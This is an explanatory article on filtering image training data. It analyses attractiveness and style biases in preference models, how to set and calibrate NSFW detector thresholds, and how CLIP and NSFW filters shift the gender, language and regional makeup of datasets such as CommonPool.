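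The comparison of matched pictures is closer to filtering because it measures gaps between finished images. Even a small gap can matter if the filter is strict. Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores whose averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations. Keeping the top half of the pool would keep 54% of the higher-scoring group and 46% of the other. Keeping only the top tenth would keep 11.7% and 8.3%, so the first group would be about 40% larger than the second.

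### Attractive faces

In the earlier example of two portraits, PickScore gave the higher score to the one from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, which has misshapen irises and unnaturally smooth skin. The other, from the 2026 model GPT-Image-2, has no obvious faults. Mannering and colleagues had asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for an attractive face and GPT-Image-2 for an unattractive version of the same face. ImageReward, HPSv2.1 and a fourth preference model, MPS, also gave the Stable Diffusion portrait the higher score.

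Human judgements showed the same tendency. Mannering and colleagues analysed the answers of 47 people, who each ranked 20 sets of four faces. The team told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs, whose quality should hardly differ. Between those two, people tended to rank the more attractive person higher, even when told to judge only fidelity and quality. The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings.

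To test the models, the team took 100 photographs of celebrities and used an image editor to change 40 attributes one at a time, including age, face shape, hair colour and "attractive", a label that came with the photographs. They made each edit at four strengths, which produced 16,000 faces. They then scored every face against the caption "a photo of a face" and calculated how closely the score followed the strength of each edit.

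| Preference model | Correlation with "attractive" | Rank among 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

Attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with scores from four of the five models. Other correlations also followed familiar beauty standards, with PickScore higher for younger faces (0.56) and HPSv2.1 lower for heavier ones (−0.58). "Attractive" was not among the five strongest correlates for plain CLIP or LAION's aesthetic predictor. PickScore and HPSv2.1 both started from CLIP, so they probably acquired this bias from the human choices used to train them.

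More detailed captions that a language model wrote for each image usually weakened the correlation but removed it only for ImageReward. ImageReward's annotation rules put less weight on personal taste, which could explain its smaller bias, but its design and training images also differ from those of the others.

The image editor may have changed more than attractiveness. If it also made a "less attractive" face blurrier, as it might have, a lower score would be justified. The team therefore tested HPSv3 on two collections of real photographs with attractiveness labels, and found a correlation of 0.35 between score and attractiveness in each. At that level, attractiveness would account for about 12% of the variation in score. The effect is weaker than the edited faces suggested, but editing faults cannot explain it.

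Optimising for HPSv2.1 could even produce the opposite of what the prompt asked for. PixArt-α's images initially matched the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" quite well, with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 ReNO steps, the HPSv2.1 score had risen, but the average attractiveness was 0.87 and the images matched the prompt less well. As with the NSFW results, filtering by the score would have a smaller effect than optimising for it, but it would still work against a curator who wanted ordinary-looking faces.

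Mannering and colleagues tried to correct the scores after the fact. They trained a model to predict a face's attractiveness, A, and used it to turn the original score S into an adjusted score:

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁.

For example, if β₀ were −2 and β₁ were 1, a face with an attractiveness of 0.9 would lose 0.8 points and one with 0.2 would gain 0.6. The team chose the real values by minimising the sum of two penalties. The first grows as the adjusted scores move away from the originals. The second is the mutual information between A and Ŝ, which measures how much a face's attractiveness reveals about its adjusted score and is zero if it reveals nothing.

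They fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested it on 9,000 others. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, it reduced the correlation between HPSv3 scores and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all combinations of four preference models and five generators, the highest remaining correlation was 0.11.

A curator could apply this correction with little extra work before filtering portraits. However, the attractiveness model agreed with human labels only 81% of the time on a yes-or-no version of the task, and it reflects the tastes of the people who supplied those labels. A low correlation also doesn't show that the adjusted scores still predict which image people would choose. Asking annotators about fidelity rather than taste would reduce the bias at its source, but that helps only the developers of future preference models.

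### Pictures that are meant to look bad

Some good pictures are deliberately ugly, and Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that preference models penalise them even when the prompt asks for them. They took 300 ordinary captions and had a vision-language model add deliberate "flaws" such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a bleak mood. Ten generators then made one image from each original caption and one from each altered caption. Several scorers rated both images against the altered caption, and the researchers checked whether the image that fitted it better scored higher. For the correct answers, they used the judgements of a large vision-language model, which agreed well with those of people.

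| Scorer | Better-fitting image scored higher |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

CLIP and BLIP did best, so the captions were not too difficult for small models. The preference models built on them did worse, so training on human choices seems to have weakened an ability the original models had. The damage varied widely. PickScore did about as well as GPT-5, which scored 85.3%, while HPSv3 gave the wrong image the higher score in most pairs. Yet HPSv3 predicted human choices best in the tests by Ma and colleagues, so a model that predicts ordinary preferences accurately may still misjudge unusual requests.

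A second test changed only the expression on a face. The researchers generated happy faces, edited them to look angry, fearful or sad, and checked whether each scorer rated the edited face higher when the prompt described the negative emotion. HPSv3 rated the angry face above the happy one only 19% of the time, the fearful face 32% and the sad face 44%. BLIP's figures were 96%, 79% and 95%.

Real photographs did no better. The researchers selected 2,928 photography-website pictures with deliberate blur, grain, odd exposure or similar effects. They generated a clean picture of the same subject for each and scored both against a caption that described the effect. HPSv3 rated the clean picture 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 15. The gap was 13.2 points for photographs that imitated damaged film.

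Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 paintings, which averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, below the output of most modern image generators. This is weaker evidence than the photographs because the paintings and the generated images had different captions, and preference scores are not reliably comparable across captions. Comparing a blurred photograph with a clean picture under the same caption avoids that problem.

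### When taste is the right measure

Developers of preference models can reply that the scores are supposed to record taste. If most people like clean, cheerful pictures of attractive people, a model that predicts their choices should give those pictures high scores. Guo and colleagues accept part of this argument. They agree that an average taste exists statistically, and they describe the scores as the intended result of training rather than a technical failure.

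The reply holds when a curator is ranking pictures for an audience. A company choosing among four greeting card designs wants to know which one customers will like, so a low score for a gloomy design is useful. Even then, the score has to come from people like the customers. Guo and colleagues point out that 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40, and that training only on pairs with strong agreement removed cases where tastes differed.

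The appeal to taste fails when a curator uses the score to measure quality. A photographer may have intended a protest photograph to be grainy, and a portrait isn't defective because its subject is plain-looking. If the curator only wanted to discard badly drawn pictures, taste doesn't justify giving a competent picture of an Asian doctor a lower score.

Preference scores also fail as measures of text match. If a prompt asks for an angry face, a score that rewards a happy one because most people prefer happy faces is wrong about the match. Direct human votes have a similar limitation. On the public leaderboard that Ban and colleagues studied, where users vote for the image they prefer, Recraft V4 ranked 29th and HunyuanImage 3.0 ranked 15th. But on the team's faithfulness checklist, Recraft satisfied 78.7% of the requirements and HunyuanImage 60.9%.

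Guo and colleagues argue that developers should not sacrifice minority tastes to please the majority. This is easiest to defend when a user asks for something unusual, since following the request takes nothing away from anyone else. When a prompt doesn't specify a style, the generator needs a default, and a popular one is reasonable. Web images are harder to judge because their captions rarely mention style. A picture captioned "street at night" may be blurred on purpose or by accident, and a curator who uses HPSv3 as a quality filter is likely to discard both kinds.

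## Setting the threshold

The number of good images a filter discards depends on both its scores and its threshold. Lowering an NSFW threshold catches more NSFW images but also discards more acceptable ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common NSFW images are in the pool and how bad each kind of error is.

### A million images, two settings

Suppose a pool of a million images contains 10,000 NSFW ones, a prevalence of 1%. At a strict setting, the detector catches 95% of the NSFW images and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable ones, so it removes 9,500 NSFW images and 49,500 acceptable ones. At a looser setting, it catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.5%, so it removes 8,000 NSFW images and 4,950 acceptable ones. The table repeats the calculation for a prevalence of 3.5%.

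| Prevalence | Setting | Images removed | NSFW share of those removed | NSFW images left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Strict | 59,000 | 16% | 500 |
| 1% | Looser | 12,950 | 62% | 2,000 |
| 3.5% | Strict | 81,500 | 41% | 1,750 |
| 3.5% | Looser | 32,825 | 85% | 7,000 |

In the pool that is 1% NSFW, moving from the looser setting to the strict one removes another 1,500 NSFW images but also 44,550 acceptable ones, or about 30 for each NSFW image. In the pool that is 3.5% NSFW, the same change removes about 8 acceptable images for each additional NSFW image. A curator willing to lose up to 15 acceptable images per NSFW image removed should therefore choose the looser setting for the first pool and the strict one for the second, even though the detector is the same.

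*DataComp* (2023) ran Google's commercial detector for explicit images on 40,000 random images from its web pool. The detector flagged 3.5% of them, though the true prevalence may differ. *DataComp* also retrained LAION's detector and tried three thresholds on the same images. The retrained detector flagged 7.2% at a threshold of 0.3, 9.1% at 0.2 and 14.4% at 0.1.

The team chose a threshold of 0.1 because the detector then caught most of the images that Google's detector had flagged. At this threshold it flagged 14.4% of images, while Google's flagged 3.5%. Even if it caught every image Google's had flagged, about three quarters of the images it removed had passed Google's check. The published false positive rate of 3.6% relative to Google doesn't fit these figures, which imply that the detector flagged at least 11% of the images Google's had passed.

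The strict setting in the example is close to a published result. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes an early detector that caught 96.45% of NSFW images and discarded 7.96% of safe ones. If 1% of images were NSFW, this detector would remove about 88,000 of a million images, and only 11% of those removed would be NSFW.

### The cost rule

If a curator can put a cost on each kind of error, the best threshold follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that an image is NSFW, C_FP the cost of discarding an acceptable image and C_FN the cost of keeping an NSFW one. Discarding the image has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it is a mistake only if the image is acceptable. Keeping it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The curator should discard it when keeping it would cost more:

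p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP.

Collecting the terms with p on one side gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on how bad it is to keep an NSFW image relative to discarding an acceptable one. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If keeping one NSFW image is as bad as discarding 19 acceptable ones, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05.

Developers rarely publish how serious they considered each kind of error, but some have explained why they considered missed images so serious. In 2022, Stability AI strictly filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes the company's founder, Emad Mostaque: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." Anyone can download and alter an open model, and one that had learned to draw both might combine them. Fortune (2022) reported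 that some users accused the company of censorship.

Some errors can also be more serious than others within one dataset. *mOSCAR* (2024) describes a collection of text and images from web pages in 163 languages. Its developers removed a page if a specialised detector gave any image on it a score above 0.4 for child sexual abuse material. They deliberately set this threshold low to miss fewer such images, accepting more false alarms.

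The rule assumes that every acceptable image is equally valuable. That is roughly true of dog pictures in a pool with 200,000 of them, but losing 100 of the only 300 pictures of a regional dance would do much more damage than losing 100 dog pictures. A curator can set a higher C_FP for rare subjects if they know which images show those subjects.

### Calibration

The cost rule requires a probability, but a detector outputs a score. The score is calibrated if it matches the share of images with that score that are NSFW, so about 70% of images scoring around 0.7 would be NSFW. A score between 0 and 1 isn't necessarily calibrated, although NVIDIA calls the output of LAION's detector a probability.

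One reason is the mix of images used in training. According to *DataComp*, the training data for LAION's detector contained 682,000 images, roughly half of them NSFW. A detector that is perfectly calibrated on such a mix will give scores that are far too high on a pool where NSFW images are rare. If nothing but the prevalence π has changed, the correction is

p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × π / (1 − π),

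where s is the score. At a prevalence of 1%, the last factor is 1/99. A score of 0.5 then means a 1% probability that the image is NSFW, a score of 0.9 means 8%, and a score of 0.99 means 50%.

This correction assumes that the NSFW and acceptable images in the pool look like those in the training data. Generated images often don't, and LAION's detector did worse on them in tests by Qu and colleagues. A generator might give every portrait the smooth skin and soft light of a glamour photograph, which could raise the scores of harmless ones. It might also draw distorted nudes that score low. The correction cannot fix both errors because it shifts all the scores in the same direction, so the curator has to label some of the generated images.

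OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a check of this kind, which OpenAI did while building a classifier to block "racy" pictures from its image generator. It first labelled the training images by whether their prompts looked unsafe, but these labels were often wrong because many unsafe prompts had produced safe images. OpenAI then scored the images with a Microsoft service. It found the service's yes-or-no decisions unreliable, so it ranked the images by score, checked 1,024 by hand and set its own threshold for relabelling the rest.

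The relabelling improved the classifier itself. On OpenAI's main test, the false positive rate fell from 16.9% to 9.6%, while the share of racy images caught barely changed, from 87.6% to 87.4%. Raising the old classifier's threshold could have done this only if many safe images, and hardly any racy ones, scored just above it.

A curator can calibrate an existing detector by dividing its scores into bands and labelling a random sample from each. If 12 of 200 sampled images with scores between 0.6 and 0.7 are NSFW, the estimated probability for that band is 6%. A curator whose cutoff is a 5% probability would discard the band. However, the true share could be about 3% to 10%, so bands near the cutoff need more labels. The estimates apply only to the pool that was sampled, so images from a new generator need their own sample.

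### LAION's detector, from 0.1 to 0.98

Published thresholds for LAION's detector vary widely. LAION-400M gave users only three labels: "unlikely", "unsure" and "NSFW". *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of that collection, found the labels unreliable for filtering. The English part of LAION-5B came with continuous scores, and *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) gives 0.5 as the suggested threshold. NVIDIA uses the same value by default. Leu and colleagues used 0.7 in their audit, and *Haste Makes Waste?* used 0.2, which it calls conservative.

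Stability AI used two very different thresholds within weeks. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, it discarded images that its NSFW filter scored above 0.1. *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says the resulting dataset improved pictures of architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company therefore loosened the filter for version 2.1 to reduce false positives.

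The announcement doesn't give the new threshold, but Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1 Model Card* does. Stability AI trained the 2.0 model for another 55,000 steps at a threshold of 0.1, then for 155,000 more at 0.98. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* lists 220,000 extra steps at 0.98 for a lower-resolution version. The v2-1 card's general description of the training data still mentions only 0.1, so a reader who skips the opening paragraph would think the strict filter was still in place.

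The cost rule gives C_FN / C_FP = (1 − t) / t, so each threshold t implies how heavily the developers weigh a false negative relative to a false positive. The third column below treats the score as a probability. The last column corrects for training on a half-NSFW mix, assuming a prevalence of 1%.

| Threshold | Where used | Acceptable images that one missed NSFW image is worth | The same, after correction |
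|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Stable Diffusion 2.0; DataComp's retrained version | 9 | 891 |
| 0.2 | Experiments on fast image generators | 4 | 396 |
| 0.5 | LAION's suggestion; NeMo Curator's default | 1 | 99 |
| 0.7 | Audit of gender, skin tone and age | 0.4 | 42 |
| 0.98 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.02 | 2 |

If the 0.98 threshold were a probability, it would mean that Stability AI considered losing one acceptable picture as bad as keeping 49 NSFW ones. That is hard to believe, since the company had just stressed the danger of NSFW content. After correction, a score of 0.98 means a probability of about 33% that a picture is NSFW, and the threshold looks much more reasonable. The exact figures in the last column depend on an assumed prevalence and on the detector being calibrated on its training mix. Stability AI says the looser filter still removed adult content, but it published no error rates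 for either setting.

### The same number with other scores

A threshold of 0.2 is strict for LAION's detector, but it is NudeNet's default confidence threshold for a box. *Haste Makes Waste?* also used NudeNet at 0.2, while *mOSCAR* required a confidence of 0.5 from it.

Thresholds can also differ in which classes they cover. The *mOSCAR* pipeline used a detector with the same five classes as NSFWJS and applied a threshold of 0.8 to the sum of the porn and hentai probabilities. For their five-class detector, Leu and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.7 to the porn probability alone. An image with 0.45 for porn and 0.40 for hentai would exceed the first threshold, with a total of 0.85, but fall well below the second, so the rule with the higher threshold is stricter for this image.

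The same problem affects CLIP similarity. The audit by Hong and colleagues showed that DataComp's top 30% starts at a lower similarity with one CLIP model than with another. *DataComp* shows that the first model's scores are also spread more evenly, so changing the threshold by 0.01 would remove a different share of images with each model.

LAION's cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.28 and DataComp's top 30% all discard most of the pool, and the developers chose them mainly by how well the resulting models performed. In one DataComp comparison, a model trained on images with alignment scores above 0.3 and English captions reached 20.9% accuracy on ImageNet, while one trained on the top 30% reached 28.7%. The first filter kept fewer images and excluded non-English captions, so the comparison doesn't show that a percentage cut-off is inherently better than a fixed one.

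A CLIP threshold chosen for one set of captions may not suit new captions for the same images. CLIP reads at most 77 tokens (word pieces) and ignores the rest. Aubin and colleagues found that its scores agreed poorly with human judgements of long captions, most of which exceeded that limit. A curator who replaces short web captions with detailed machine-written ones should therefore choose a new threshold or use a version of CLIP that accepts longer texts.

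### When any detector can veto an image

Aubin and colleagues removed an image from MONET if any of three NSFW detectors flagged it. This removed 1.19 million images, about 1% of the pool. They set the threshold for their own detector by hand and used the recommended threshold for Bumble's Private Detector. The third detector, Falcon, output only a yes or no.

To see what the thresholds did, the team split the scores from its own detector and from Private Detector into five bands each and looked at example images. The images became gradually more explicit as the scores rose. Just above the threshold, the images that the team's detector rejected were only mildly unsafe. Private Detector's corresponding band included harmless images such as nude sculptures and paintings.

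A lenient detector can still reject many harmless images. In the example of a million images, even the looser setting discarded 4,950 acceptable ones. The MONET team calls Falcon "highly conservative" because many of the images it rejected were mild or not clearly unsafe. But Falcon is probably Falconsai's detector, which was the most lenient of those that Panchal and colleagues tested.

A veto always lowers the false negative rate or leaves it unchanged, because an NSFW image has to get past every detector. It raises the false positive rate for the same reason, since an acceptable image must pass every check to stay. The combined false positive rate is at least as high as the highest single rate and at most the sum of them all. Suppose three detectors each miss 20% of NSFW images and wrongly flag 5% of acceptable ones, and that their errors are independent. In the pool with 10,000 NSFW images,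 the curator would get these results:

| Images discarded if flagged by | False positive rate | False negative rate | Acceptable images lost | NSFW images left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector used alone | 5% | 20% | 49,500 | 2,000 |
| Any of the three | 14.3% | 0.8% | 141,200 | 80 |
| At least two of the three | 0.7% | 10.4% | 7,200 | 1,040 |
| All three | 0.01% | 48.8% | 120 | 4,880 |

A majority vote improves both error rates here, but the improvement is smaller with real detectors because their errors are not independent, especially if they share CLIP vectors or the same narrow definition of NSFW. A curator who wants the safety of a veto but wants to lose fewer acceptable images can make each detector less strict. If their errors are independent, three detectors that each wrongly flag 1.7% of acceptable images will together wrongly flag about 5%.

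Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, measured how much four real detectors overlap on 1.5 million web images from the MONET dataset, which had already passed its own filters. LlavaGuard flagged 0.94% of the images, ShieldGemma 2 1.07%, the Stable Diffusion checker 1.18% and Llama Guard 3 Vision 3.38%. A veto, which removes any image that at least one detector flags, would have removed 6.1%. Since the four rates add up to only 6.57%, fewer than one image in 200 can have been flagged by more than one detector.

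The same detectors disagreed more on 7.94 million generated images, flagging between 1.2% (LlavaGuard) and 12.8% (Llama Guard) of them. Of the images that LlavaGuard called safe, at least one of the other three detectors flagged 14.7%, but two or more flagged only 1.0%. Nearly all the images that a veto would remove were therefore flagged by a single detector. That detector was usually Llama Guard, which Meta warns against using on images alone. Nobody labelled these images by hand, so it is unclear how many of the flags were wrong.

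If any one detector can veto an image, the filter can also inherit that detector's bias. In the audit by Leu and colleagues, LAION's detector flagged far more women than men in Conceptual Captions. Giving all three audited detectors a veto would have removed 18.5–25.2% of the women and 4.1–5.0% of the men. The ratio between these rates would be lower than with LAION's detector alone, but only because the filter would discard many more men.

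The *mOSCAR* team used the opposite rule and tagged an image only if both the five-class detector and NudeNet flagged it. The team had found that the first was gender-biased and the second often flagged pictures without people. Requiring agreement limits both problems, since a harmless picture is tagged only if both detectors misclassify it. The filter removed the entire page if one image was tagged, which eliminated 0.5% of all images.

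The team then inspected 1,000 removed images and found that 63.4% were NSFW. The rest may include harmless pictures that shared a page with a flagged one, so the detectors themselves could have been more precise than this figure suggests. Another 1,000 images from the remaining data contained no NSFW content, which is compatible with a true NSFW share of up to about 0.3% in that data. The NSFW images that the filter removed also made up about 0.3% of the pool, so it could have missed almost as many as it caught.

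A single detector can work like a veto if it scores several parts of an image. OpenAI ran its classifier on three overlapping crops of each image and used the highest score. On 64 difficult images, many with only a small offensive area, this raised the share caught from 64.1% to 78.1%. The false positive rate on the main test stayed at 10.4%, perhaps because those images were square, which made the three crops identical.

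### Separate thresholds for categories and groups

A curator can also shift from one broad filter to several narrow ones. OpenAI designed its filters for DALL·E 2 to miss as few explicit images as possible. For DALL·E 3, it relaxed the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added specific ones for graphic sexual content, hateful images and other important categories. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it "lowered the threshold", which would make most NSFW filters stricter, but its explanation makes clear that the filters removed fewer images.

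OpenAI wanted more training data and a model less biased against generating women, whose pictures had been over-represented among the images removed as sexual. It gives two possible causes for this: the web contains more sexualised pictures of women, and the classifier may have learned a bias in training. It did not publish the thresholds or the number of images the change restored.

Narrow filters let the curator choose how strictly to filter each kind of content. Of the generated images that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe in a study by Friedrich and colleagues, 37.5% were flagged for weapons and 27.9% for nudity. A curator concerned about nudity but not weapons would needlessly lose many images by discarding everything labeled unsafe. The team recommends filtering by category, with the strictest filters for nudity and sexual content, because training examples of these had the clearest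 effect on what its models generated.

Discourse, which makes forum software, let administrators set separate thresholds for drawings, hentai, porn and "sexy" pictures. But using the same threshold for every class can have very uneven effects. *DataComp* filtered captions with a text classifier that gives separate scores for obscenity, insults, sexual content and other problems. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the share of captions flagged as sexually explicit from 1.0% to 2.0%, and the share flagged as obscene from 0.8% to 33.4%. *DataComp* kept 0.1 for every class.

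If the costs are the same for all images, the cost rule sets one threshold on the probability that an image is NSFW. Separate thresholds on the raw score make sense when the same score corresponds to different probabilities in different groups. For example, if 60% of photographs with a score of 0.8 are NSFW but only 5% of paintings with that score are, the curator can calibrate photographs and paintings separately. The same method could correct a detector that gives harmless pictures of women higher scores than equally harmless pictures of men.

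Calibrating the detector by group would not remove a gap caused by the pool itself. Suppose 5% of a pool's pictures of women and 1% of its pictures of men are NSFW, and that in both groups a certain pose is ten times as common in NSFW pictures as in acceptable ones. A picture with this pose then has a 34% chance of being NSFW if it shows a woman and a 9% chance if it shows a man. With a threshold of 20%, even a perfectly calibrated detector would discard the woman's picture and keep the man's. The two causes OpenAI gives, a biased classifier and a skewed pool, therefore need different remedies. Calibration by group can correct the classifier, but if the web has more sexualised pictures of women, a curator who wants equal false positive rates has to miss more NSFW pictures of women or discard more acceptable pictures of men.

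Separate thresholds also require more labels. Labelling 200 images for each of 1,000 subjects would take 200,000 labels, so broad groups such as photographs, paintings and drawings are more practical. Four generated images are far too few to calibrate a threshold for a single prompt.

Hoak and McDaniel ranked images by text match within each texture class. Ranking within a group requires no labels, but it works poorly for removing NSFW images. Dropping the quarter of images with the highest NSFW scores for every prompt would discard harmless images of teapots and keep three quarters of the images made from a pornographic prompt.

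*mOSCAR* filtered the text and images on web pages by rank instead of by a fixed cosine similarity threshold, which would have favoured some languages and short, caption-like paragraphs. It compared each paragraph with an image from its page and 63 random images from other pages in the same language, and kept the paragraph if the image from its page ranked in the top 8 of the 64. It tested images against paragraphs in the same way. On average, the two tests removed 35% of the paragraphs and 10% of the images on a page.

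This rule adapts to each language, but it is less strict on pages with more images. An unrelated paragraph has a one-in-eight chance of passing with any single image, and it needs to pass with only one. On a page with four images, it would pass about 41% of the time if the chances were independent.

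## Measuring how a filter changes the dataset

After setting a threshold, curators can measure which groups' shares of the dataset grew or shrank, as long as they still have the unfiltered images.

### A group's share before and after

Suppose a group makes up a share s of a pool of N images. The filter keeps a fraction r of the group and a fraction R of the whole pool, so N × s × r of the group's images remain, out of N × R images in total. Dividing the first number by the second gives

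new share = s × r / R.

A group's share of the dataset grows if its pass rate r is higher than the overall pass rate R, and shrinks if r is lower. A curator can estimate both rates by labeling a random sample of the pool and running the filter on it.

Leu and colleagues published enough figures to calculate what LAION's detector, at a threshold of 0.7, would do to the balance of women and men in their two collections:

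| Single-gender images | Women: before → after | Men: before → after | Women's share: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | 3,611 → 3,426 | 8,017 → 7,953 | 31.1% → 30.1% |
| Conceptual Captions | 4,037 → 3,289 | 7,069 → 7,022 | 36.3% → 31.9% |

In Conceptual Captions, the ratio of images of men to images of women would rise from 1.75 to 2.14. The audit treated all these photographs as harmless, so the whole change counts as error. In an ordinary pool, some of the removed images really are NSFW, and the formula can't separate those from the mistakes.

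The detector flagged images of women in MSCOCO six times as often as images of men, but women's share fell by only one percentage point because the detector kept nearly all the images of both groups. The share depends on the ratio between the pass rates, so a filter that discards most of the pool can skew the data more with a similar percentage-point gap. For two groups of equal size, pass rates of 99% and 95% produce a 51:49 split, while 28% and 24% produce 54:46.

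Small gaps between groups' pass rates also add up over several filters. If each filter passes 95% of one group and 90% of another, an even split becomes 51:49 after one filter, 54:46 after three and 61:39 after eight. The first training stage of Qwen-Image-2.0 uses eight filters. This calculation assumes that each filter's pass rates stay the same regardless of what earlier filters removed. Filters that share CLIP vectors may reject the same images, which leaves less for later filters to remove and makes the final shift smaller. Measuring the pass rate of the whole pipeline is therefore safer than multiplying pass rates measured separately on the raw pool.

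### What CLIP filtering did to CommonPool

Hong and colleagues measured pass rates on the small version of CommonPool, which has 12.8 million image-text pairs. DataComp's developers had already run their NSFW filters on it. Hong and colleagues then applied the CLIP filter, keeping the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity, or 3.84 million. CommonPool doesn't label the people in it, so the researchers inferred labels from the captions, faces and websites.

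Hong and colleagues first searched the captions for identity words, a method OpenAI has also used to check its filters. They left out "black" and "white" because these words mostly described clothes. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. Earlier research had found the same pattern in blocklists that remove offensive text, but CLIP was not trained to detect it.

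Of the captions with "woman" or "women", 61% passed, about twice the 30% rate for the whole pool. The search words were English, and 48% of all English captions passed, so the gap doesn't show that the filter favours pictures of women. Comparing identity words with one another is more informative than comparing them with the overall rate.

Captions with words such as "Asian" or "Latina" passed more often if they also mentioned women than if they mentioned men, while captions with "European" passed more often if they mentioned men. These results are tentative because some combinations had as few as ten captions.

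Hong and colleagues then looked for everyday words whose pass rate depended on the gender mentioned beside them. Captions with "queen", "girl" or "valentines" passed more often when they mentioned women, and those with "technology", "career" or "person" passed more often when they mentioned men. The researchers conclude that the filter passes stereotypical pairings more often. Their examples fit that conclusion, but they are the 20 words with the widest gaps in each direction, and some appeared in little more than 100 captions. If a word occurred in 50 captions about women and 50 about men, its two pass rates could differ by almost 20 points by chance.

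The evidence on language is stronger. In a random sample of 100,000 captions, 35.5% were in English, and 48% of those passed. If the overall pass rate in the sample was also 30%, English's share after filtering would be 35.5% × 48 / 30, or about 57%, and only about 20% of the other captions would have passed. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next highest pass rates. Languages that were rarer in the pool generally had lower pass rates.

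Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification because the filter removes a larger share of groups that were already under-represented. They found a similar pattern across regions, where websites with Western country domains mostly had the highest pass rates and those with non-Western domains the lowest. Among English captions alone, the gap was smaller and some non-Western regions had high pass rates, so language explains part of the gap.

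### Faces in CommonPool

To estimate gender and age, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face-analysis service, Rekognition, on 100,000 images. It detected exactly one face in each of about 11,000 images. There were 42.1% more male faces than female ones before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so the female share of faces fell from 41.3% to 37.9%. This change and the reported gap of 3.8 percentage points between the pass rates for men and women imply that the rates were about 29% for men and 25% for women.

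They checked this with a second method that compared each face's CLIP vector with those of 597 people who had reported their own gender and race. It gave each face the gender of its seven closest matches and left out images where those seven disagreed. By this method, 608 of 2,444 female faces (25%) and 847 of 3,070 male faces (28%) passed the filter. The gap is 2.7 points with a margin of error of about 2.3, so it is probably real but could be very small.

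The gender gap reversed with age. Among people who looked younger than 20, girls outnumbered boys and passed the filter more often. Above 20, men outnumbered women and passed more often, and the pass rate was especially low for older women. Both patterns fit exclusion amplification, but a curator who looked only at the overall gender figures would miss that the filter removed a larger share of boys than girls in the younger group.

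The results for race fit exclusion amplification less well. The CLIP-based method classified 66.8% of the faces as White, so White faces would be expected to have the highest pass rate. Instead, Black faces passed most often, followed by Latino, White and Asian faces. The pass rates were 35% for Black men and 29% for Black women. The filter therefore increased the share of Black faces and reduced that of Asian faces, though both groups were small. A curator can't predict from a group's size alone whether its share will grow or shrink.

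All these results depend on imputed labels. Rekognition has only two gender labels, and face-analysis tools make more errors on some groups than on others. If the errors are random, the measured gap will be smaller than the real one, because each labelled group will contain some members of the other. Errors that depend on picture quality could create a gap where none exists. The second method doesn't remove this risk, because it used the faces Rekognition had found.

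Human labels would not remove the uncertainty in measurements of race. When Girrbach and colleagues checked their classifier's race labels for LAION-400M, two people agreed only slightly more with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.65) than with the classifier (0.64).

A difference in pass rates also doesn't show that the filter responded to gender or race. If websites with careful captions showed more men, an unbiased image-text alignment score would still pass a larger share of the images of men. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the finished dataset is skewed whatever the cause.

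### Explicit and commercial websites

Hong and colleagues also used a directory from the internet company Cloudflare to look up the websites behind about 400,000 pairs. It listed the sources of 4,104 pairs (1.03%) as pornographic, violent or otherwise NSFW, although DataComp's filters had already run. The CLIP filter kept 1,038 of these pairs. At the same rates, the full CommonPool of 12.8 billion pairs would contain about 130 million from such sites before CLIP filtering and 33 million after it.

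An image from an explicit site isn't necessarily explicit, so Hong and colleagues read the captions, though they did not look at the images. They found 211 sexually explicit captions, of which 11 passed the CLIP filter. That 5% pass rate is far below the overall 30%, even though nobody designed the filter to remove explicit captions. They estimate that 250,000 to 450,000 explicit captions would remain in the full pool after CLIP filtering. Because the estimate rests on only 11 captions, a range of about 180,000 to 630,000 would be more realistic.

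Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category, 20 percentage points above the next, probably because they need accurate captions to sell their pictures. The filter therefore increased the share of posed, commercial photographs, a change that counting women and men would not reveal.

### What the aesthetic predictor prefers

Aesthetic filters and CLIP filters can favour different groups. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the improved version of LAION's aesthetic predictor. They compared the LAION-Aesthetics collection, about 1.2 billion images with English captions and scores of at least 4.5, with the roughly 625,000 images that scored 6.5 or more.

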